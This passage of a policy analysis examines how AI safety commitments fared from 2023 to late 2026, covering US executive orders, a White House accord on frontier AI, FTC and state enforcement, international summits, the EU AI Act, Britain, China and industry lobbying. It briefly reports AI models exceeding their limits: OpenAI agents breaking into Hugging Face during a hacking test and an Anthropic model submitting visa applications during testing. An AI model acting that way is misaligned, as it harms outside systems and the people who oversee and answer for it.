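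Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the draft had given the government 90 days of access to each model, and the final order gave it 30.

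| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report on training, security and safety tests | Let the government examine the model |
| When | During training and after tests | Up to 30 days before other partners get it |
| Which models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Those that meet a classified test of ability |
| Mandatory | Yes | No |

Some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled", as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The new order's capability test may stay useful longer than Biden's fixed threshold of computing operations.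 But because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly or keep it up to date.

The Federal Register text rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created it by order without a statute to rely on. But the government already had a statute covering exports. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the latest Mythos model. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block all users. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

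OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted. The company said this should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme was really involuntary licensing. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner notes that outsiders still do not know which models it covers, or whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information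 about it.

The 2026 commitment grew in practice while its text stayed weak, and this growth is as hard for the public to see as erosion would be. A company cannot tell in advance what the government will demand, and a later government could stop demanding it without changing the text.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four points. On 3 December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on dates for the four points.

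| What each company promised | What it must do by when |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
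| An independent committee of the board to oversee all this | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions open.

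The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges were. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company also chooses its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The wording on board meetings, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is loose enough that a company could miss the date without breaking its promise.

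The task force has gone further than the accord in one respect. In October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). It has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Its 120-day term began in mid-October and ends in February (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

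### Why Trump changed course

The timing suggests that events prompted the June order and the accord. The White House started work on the order after Mythos appeared. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Duball says that incident set off the push that led to the accord. Meta and Anthropic also disclosed incidents, and the accord's promise about hacking directly addresses them.

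Another possible explanation is that the administration wanted a weapon against Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over a contract. Londoño told O'Brien in June that the order gave officials enough discretion to "weaponize" it against companies like Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal arbitrary. The dispute may well have affected how the government treated Anthropic, but it cannot explain the limits on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had no such dispute.

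The accord also came five weeks before the midterm elections, in which AI was a prominent issue. But according to WilmerHale, candidates campaigned mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The accord covers none of these, so its promises seem an unlikely way for Trump to win votes.

The companies probably shaped the result more than they caused it. Some were glad to have an accord they could accept. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. They had learned that having no rules could be worse for them than having known rules. This is an unusual form of policy feedback, in which unpredictable interventions create demand for a law.

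Trump rejected the first draft about six weeks after Mythos appeared, so Mythos alone was not enough. The events seem to have worked by giving security agency officials a reason to want supervision. The June order gave the head of the National Security Agency a leading part in deciding which models to examine, and the agency would presumably object if a later president took away its access.

### How a pledge can become enforceable

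A company that makes a voluntary promise in public may have to keep it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The company can't defend itself by arguing that it didn't have to say anything.

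Google had voluntarily declared that it followed a set of European–American privacy principles. In 2011 the FTC charged that it had broken them when it launched its social network Buzz. Google settled and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement. The usual sequence is a promise, a charge of deception, a legally binding settlement, and fines if the company breaks the settlement.

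The FTC had confirmed a probe of AI companies by 1 October, according to Ruiz in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

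The FTC could enforce some parts of the Joint Commitment this way more easily than others. It would have a strong case against a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls, but almost no case over a promise to "aim" for a board meeting. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is harder for a pledge made to a president than for a statement on a product page.

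Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire FTC commissioners at will, so this kind of enforcement will follow the president's wishes. State attorneys general are a better safeguard. Most states have their own deception laws, and voters elect most attorneys general, so a Democratic attorney general could enforce a pledge that a company made to a Republican White House. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and the states. Companies that follow this advice will make fewer commitments and keep a larger share of them.

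### California and New York

States have also passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is little money for these companies, but the act legally requires a document that many of them used to write voluntarily.

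New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it objected to. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats his June 2026 order as building on the December one.

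An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to block one. By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury, and members of both parties had circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state laws. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse.

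The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. They may still override state laws, since the June draft had supporters in both parties, and the outgoing Congress could act in December. But a bill that removes state rules and puts little in their place now looks unlikely to pass. WilmerHale expects state and federal lawmaking to increase sharply. Trump can veto federal bills until January 2029.

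California is also enforcing safety obligations in court. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In January a new governor will replace Gavin Newsom, who could not run again, but the new governor cannot repeal the state's frontier AI law without the legislature.

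### Law, allies and accidents

Legal form explains how fast commitments ended. Biden's reporting duty rested on an executive order and ended in a day, while Trump has spent much of his second term trying to remove state statutes without success. But the federal record provides no evidence of how well a statute would have protected AI rules, because Congress never passed one. The state laws have not yet faced a hostile government in their own states.

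Legal form explains the remaining cases poorly. The testing centre survived without a statute behind it, while the government loosened the chip controls even though they had one. Support explains these two cases better. Developers and security officials both had uses for the centre, but Nvidia, which stood to gain billions of dollars from sales to China, opposed security officials over the chip controls.

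Neither the form of the commitments nor the support for them explains why federal supervision came back. The form was the same in 2026 as in 2023, an executive order and some company promises, and the president was the one who had scrapped the earlier set. Powerful new models and a series of alarming incidents had changed what his officials wanted. Outside events therefore best explain the return of federal supervision, while support best explains what lasted between January 2025 and then.

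Three years and one change of president are a small sample, and a commitment revived by alarm could fade if several years pass without new cause for alarm. The next president could drop the June order and the accord as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. The access framework would be even easier to drop, because nobody outside the government and the companies knows its terms and few people could tell if it lapsed.

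## The record of AI commitments in Europe, China and international forums

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the first international AI summit in November 2023, lost office eight months later. Joe Biden left the White House six months after that. The summits continued without them, but later hosts gave less and less attention to the dangers Sunak had called the first summit to discuss.

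### Four summits

| Summit | Main subject of the joint text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Serious risks from advanced AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Setting thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | Declined | Signed | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and its economic benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |

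At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Paris summit, Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. JD Vance, three weeks into his term as vice president, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government gave a nearly opposite reason for declining to sign the Paris declaration, saying that it included too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice.

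A change of government explains the American refusal well but the rest of the shift poorly. Macron was already president when France signed at Bletchley, and Britain's new Labour government had taken office promising stricter AI rules than Sunak's.

The United States signed again in New Delhi. Like most of the 88 countries and organisations that endorsed the declaration, it did so because the text was voluntary and committed signatories to very little. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatories had tripled since Bletchley while the commitments had become weaker, so it is a bad measure of their durability.

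Two practical results of the early summits have lasted. An international panel of scientists still publishes the report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The government testing institutes that began working together after Seoul still do, although their network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025.

Chatham House, a British think tank, expects a substantive system of AI governance to emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse than coordinating. American policy roughly followed that course in 2026, but international forums have not yet done so.

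### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

In Seoul, 16 AI companies made the most specific promises of the summit series, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

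METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the 20 had published a framework by early 2025, counting a draft from xAI. Its count was still twelve at the end of the year. xAI had promised a final version within three months and took about six.

The frameworks were thin. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored all twelve in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, and a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover only what companies wrote, not whether they followed it.

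Evidence on companies' conduct is patchier. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google denied this.

The promise to stop has weakened most. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training unilaterally whenever safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping while others continued would help nobody. Neither company had changed its leadership. Both had made their promises when the danger was distant and found them harder to keep as the models approached it, which resembles the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Anthropic's argument would not apply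 if a limit bound every developer, but the Seoul commitments never included such a limit.

### Human control, from Biden and Xi to Trump and Xi

American and Chinese leaders have twice made statements about keeping humans in charge of military AI, once before and once after a change of US president. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election victory. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI in general. Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary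 made a similar point about nuclear weapons.

Trump's position on working with China on AI was unclear in the autumn of 2026. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he told reporters the same day that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*), and then announced the voluntary accord with those companies.

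Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI rules there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him using "SI", short for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI.

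| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Using nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions that SI makes"; elsewhere, "major" operations |
| What humans must do | Keep "control" | Be "involved" |
| Record | A written summary from each government | Bessent's interview and remarks by both leaders |
| Means of checking | None given | None given |

The later statement covers far more decisions but sets a weaker standard for the human role. An officer who approves an attack in the morning is "involved" even if software then picks every target, but it would be much harder to say that the officer controls the attack. Bessent also used both "any" decision and "major" ones in a single sentence, and most of what armies use AI for could fall outside the "major" ones.

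Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, noted that neither government had released a joint text or said how it would enforce the agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had yet explained how it would work. The two governments have not defined a major operation or said which systems count as AI. It is also unclear whether they agree on what the agreement covers. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", while Xi, in remarks Faisal quotes from Chinese state media, spoke of keeping AI under human control and did not mention weapons.

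The leaders issued a written declaration with Vladimir Putin on nuclear risks that day, which would have been a natural place to repeat the 2024 promise. But apart from the nuclear dialogue, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) lists the main points as UN reform, petroleum and the International Criminal Court.

The idea behind the 2024 commitment survived, but there is little sign that Trump's officials felt bound by the commitment itself, since Bessent presented the new agreement as an achievement of Trump's trip. The simplest explanation is that neither government wants a computer to start a war, and each would have said so without the 2024 promise. American policy had required a human in nuclear launch decisions since before the Lima meeting. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was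 possible. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written text would be the clearest sign that the agreement has substance.

### Why the EU could delay its AI law but not easily repeal it

The European Union's AI Act is the most far-reaching binding AI law outside China. It became law in August 2024, and its requirements were due to take effect in stages over three years.

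No single election can undo the EU's AI Act. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a repeal. The repeal would then need the support of a majority of the European Parliament and of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

A delay has to pass through the same steps as a repeal, and it is easier only because more people will vote for it. Supporters of a law who would never accept repeal can accept a delay, particularly if preparations are late. In this case, the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

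In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European industry back. Within days a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay after all.

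A coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions had campaigned against the wider package of changes to digital law, which they saw as a historic rollback of Europeans' rights. They objected that people facing automated decisions about jobs or credit would wait longer for protection. They had much less money than their opponents. Chatham House reports that the digital industry increased its spending on lobbying in Brussels by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

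Parliament and the national governments reached a deal in May 2026, three months before the largest set of duties was due to start.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
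| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The approaching deadline helped the side that wanted a delay, because without a deal companies would have had to meet obligations in August that nobody had fully specified. But reopening the law also let its supporters add to it. The deal included a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, and it kept a public registration duty that the Commission had wanted to drop.

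The rules most closely related to AI limits were left unchanged. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must still assess and reduce severe risks. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The companies' letter had asked for a pause on these rules too. These rules may have survived because they burden a few mostly American developers, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of European firms that can complain to their own governments.

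The Commission could still narrow those rules without a new law. It can raise the 10^25 threshold itself unless Parliament or member governments object, and it decides how hard to enforce the rules. Most large developers have agreed to follow a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. Chatham House thinks the code is open to geopolitical pressure because it isn't binding.

Proposed EU laws lack the protection that enacted laws have, because the European Commission can withdraw them without a vote. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

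Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed delaying the act. The Parliament elected in 2024 was further to the right, which made the delay easier to pass, but worries about slow growth and American retaliation had changed the Commission's own priorities. The EU's many veto players protected the act from a change of government, but gave it much less protection once most governments had changed their minds about it.

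### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain has had three prime ministers since the Bletchley summit but no AI bill. Sunak said it was too early to regulate something nobody fully understood. Instead, he set up the AI Safety Institute with £100 million and asked developers to voluntarily let it test their models.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The first King's Speech under Keir Starmer, which set out the government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In early 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and postponed the bill, reportedly to stay close to the Trump administration. That summer ministers said they would prepare a broader bill instead, which delayed legislation by at least another year. Chatham House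 concluded that the government had pledged regulation but concentrated on winning American investment.

The promise failed without another election. Labour had a majority of more than 150 seats and could have passed a bill in months. Defenders of the delay could argue that a British law would have little effect on developers based in California and that the country might lose investment and early access to models. Both arguments were equally available when Labour made the promise before the election.

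Andy Burnham then replaced Starmer and inherited the manifesto. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20. But Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill.

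This order makes a British law depend on foreign governments. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Trump opposes global rules. Agreement on human oversight looks possible, since Trump and Xi have each made similar statements. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home.

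Even if the compact succeeds, it will probably be a political commitment, and Americans will elect a new president about a year after Britain's term as chair ends. With a domestic act, the next British government would at least have to repeal it publicly to abandon it. Britain's voluntary measures have lasted better than its promised law. The institute has kept testing models under all three prime ministers, though with a new name and a narrower focus on security.

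### Whether Chinese promises last longer

No election in China could bring in a party opposed to an AI limit, and Xi has had no date by which he must leave since 2018, when the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. These facts suggest that a Chinese promise would be more likely to last than an American one. One piece of evidence for this is China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which has lasted since 1964 under every leader from Mao Zedong to Xi.

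The central government can easily keep the pledge, however, because the leadership controls the weapons directly. An AI limit would depend on local officials, whose careers have long depended heavily on economic growth. Air pollution shows what can happen when national limits conflict with growth. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into air-quality monitors to make the readings look cleaner. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35 percent immediately after the central government replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors that sent it data directly. This suggests that local officials had been substantially underreporting pollution.

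Something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. China had promised to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists found that global emissions were rising again. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Small factories had gone back to the banned gas because it was cheap. Beijing ordered a crackdown, and emissions fell within about two years.

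China's compliance with its CFC commitments failed without any change in its leaders or their policy. Compliance recovered because foreigners could detect the gas in the air and the Chinese government then cared enough to act. A secret AI training run releases nothing that a station in South Korea could measure, though a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide from satellites.

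Local governments also have money at stake in AI. They announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, by one consultancy's count, and many back a local company as a regional champion. A strict compute cap would leave some of them with empty buildings and debts, and their officials might then warn a company before an inspection or accept a false report. Inspectors sent from Beijing reduced this problem in pollution control, and monitoring equipment that sent data directly to the central government, or to an international body, could do the same for AI.

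That helps only if Beijing wants to comply, and its industrial policy suggests otherwise. A national plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models below a moderate cap, so the plan does not rule out an agreement. But the officials enforcing the cap would work for a government that judges its success by how fast AI spreads.

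China's reasons to comply could also weaken as its chip industry improves. While China needs foreign chips, other countries can threaten to cut them off. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could buy because they were trying to build their own, and he guessed that the companies were "many years behind". If he is right, the threat will work for some years, then weaken at about the time China becomes most able to break an agreement that relies on it.

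Priorities at the top can also change quickly under the same leader, as they have under Xi. In late 2020 Beijing stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial technology company, and began a broad crackdown on technology firms. By February 2025 Xi was meeting their founders, including Ma, to encourage them. The government enforced its zero-COVID policy for almost three years, then dropped most of it within weeks in December 2022. It listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

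A closer precedent is the agreement Xi made with Barack Obama in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported far fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, though the decline had begun a year before the agreement. In 2018, during Trump's first trade war, American officials accused China of breaking the promise, which China denied. Although only the American president had changed, the deal seems to have failed on the Chinese side, after relations had worsened.

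One-party rule also leaves far fewer people who can make a government keep its commitments. British judges twice made ministers rewrite their climate plans, and California is suing OpenAI over its safeguards. In China, the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a journalist who exposed an illegal training run would risk prison. Outsiders would therefore find it harder to learn that a Chinese commitment was weakening, even if it weakened no faster than a Western one.

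The claim is therefore right about one danger, since no Chinese opposition leader can campaign on leaving an AI treaty and then do it. A Chinese commitment may well be safer than an American president's as long as Xi wants it kept and can see whether local officials are keeping it, but very little inside China would protect it if he lost interest.

A Chinese commitment would also have to survive Xi's departure. Leeds and colleagues found that nondemocracies tended to break alliances early when a new leader relied on different supporters. Xi is 73 and has named no successor. The Communist Party holds its next congress in autumn 2027, when Britain will be trying to get the Manchester Compact signed.

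## Who gains from continued AI development and how they act politically

American companies that would lose from an AI limit can fund opposition candidates who promise to lift it, while Chinese companies cannot. During the 2026 elections, investors and executives tied to OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic and some of its staff funded a rival network that supports stricter rules.

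### What each group has at stake

AI developers are the most obvious opponents of a strict limit, but many other people earn money from AI or want to use it. The figures below come from company accounts and filings, a Virginia state audit and a Pentagon budget request. Most are about a year old or older, and the industry has grown since.

| Group | Measure of exposure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic's future spending commitments | About $895 billion (November 2026) |
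| Chip makers | Nvidia's sales to data centres | $51.2 billion in one quarter, 90% of its revenue (to October 2025) |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft's signed contracts still to be delivered | $625 billion, about 45% of it from OpenAI (end of 2025) |
| Investors and pension savers | Share of the S&P 500 index made up by seven big technology companies | About a third (end of 2025) |
| Regions with data centres | Largest share of local revenue from data centres in the Virginia audit | 31% (2024) |
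| Defence agencies | Pentagon request for autonomous weapons and systems | $13.4 billion (fiscal year 2026) |

These sums overlap because Anthropic's commitments, which are mostly for computing and infrastructure, are also expected income for cloud companies, which buy Nvidia's chips. The sums also don't estimate what a limit would cost, since a mild compute cap would leave most of this business intact.

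Pension savers have a lot at stake in continued AI development but rarely lobby over it. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out that any voter who owns technology shares, directly or through an index fund, has done well since Donald Trump took office. Many of these voters would notice if their retirement savings fell after Congress passed a compute cap.

Defence agencies are harder to classify because they want powerful AI for themselves, yet in 2026 security officials also wanted the government to examine new models. The agencies might accept a limit on AI development that exempted their own projects, but a foreign government would have little reason to sign an agreement with that exemption.

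### Why contracts make a pause more expensive each year

Anthropic disclosed the $895 billion in commitments in a securities filing on 2 November 2026, Fortune reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company is counting on much higher sales.

Suppose a developer signs a ten-year contract every January for $10 billion of computing a year. If a pause begins just after the first signing, the developer still owes $100 billion. If it begins just after the second, the developer owes $190 billion, and just after the fifth, $400 billion. The total keeps rising as long as new contracts add more each year than the developer pays off.

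The real loss from a pause would be smaller, because the developer could use some of the computing to serve existing models and might resell or cancel the rest. But the developer would probably have bought much of that computing for training, or for customers it hoped to win with better models. If the developer could not pay its suppliers, they would lose money too.

By the same arithmetic, a limit becomes easier to keep once it has lasted a few years. If the developer in the example signs no more contracts after the fifth, it owes half as much four years later, so it has less to gain from repeal at the second presidential election than at the first. This holds only if the developer expects the limit to last.

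### What the companies pay lobbyists

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Their fourth-quarter earnings from this work were 38 percent higher than a year earlier.

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon spent $17.89 million and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.10 million. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 budget. These totals overstate what the companies spend on lobbying about AI, because they also include lobbying on taxes, privacy and other issues.

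Lobbying spending rose again in 2026. Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41 million between January and June, 8 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, by Issue One's count, or about three for every five members of Congress. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

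Higher lobbying spending does not necessarily mean more opposition to regulation. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said Anthropic lobbied mainly on export controls and safety standards, while OpenAI focused more on copyright, energy and infrastructure.

### Two networks of campaign money

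Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Half of the network's spending supported Republicans, and most of the rest supported or opposed Democrats in primaries.

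Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. By 1 December, its Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and its Republican arm had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Most of the money for both came from Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

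Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026. The company has stipulated that the non-profit cannot spend Anthropic's money on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That condition may make little difference, because the non-profit can use the money for its other work and spend more of its other donations on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

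Leading the Future's disclosure records are also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Sledge found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

These are some of the main races. The amounts come from the two trackers and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the early primary results come from Transformer (2026).

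| Race | Who spent what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores; Public First: $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
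| Illinois 8th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| North Carolina 4th District, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
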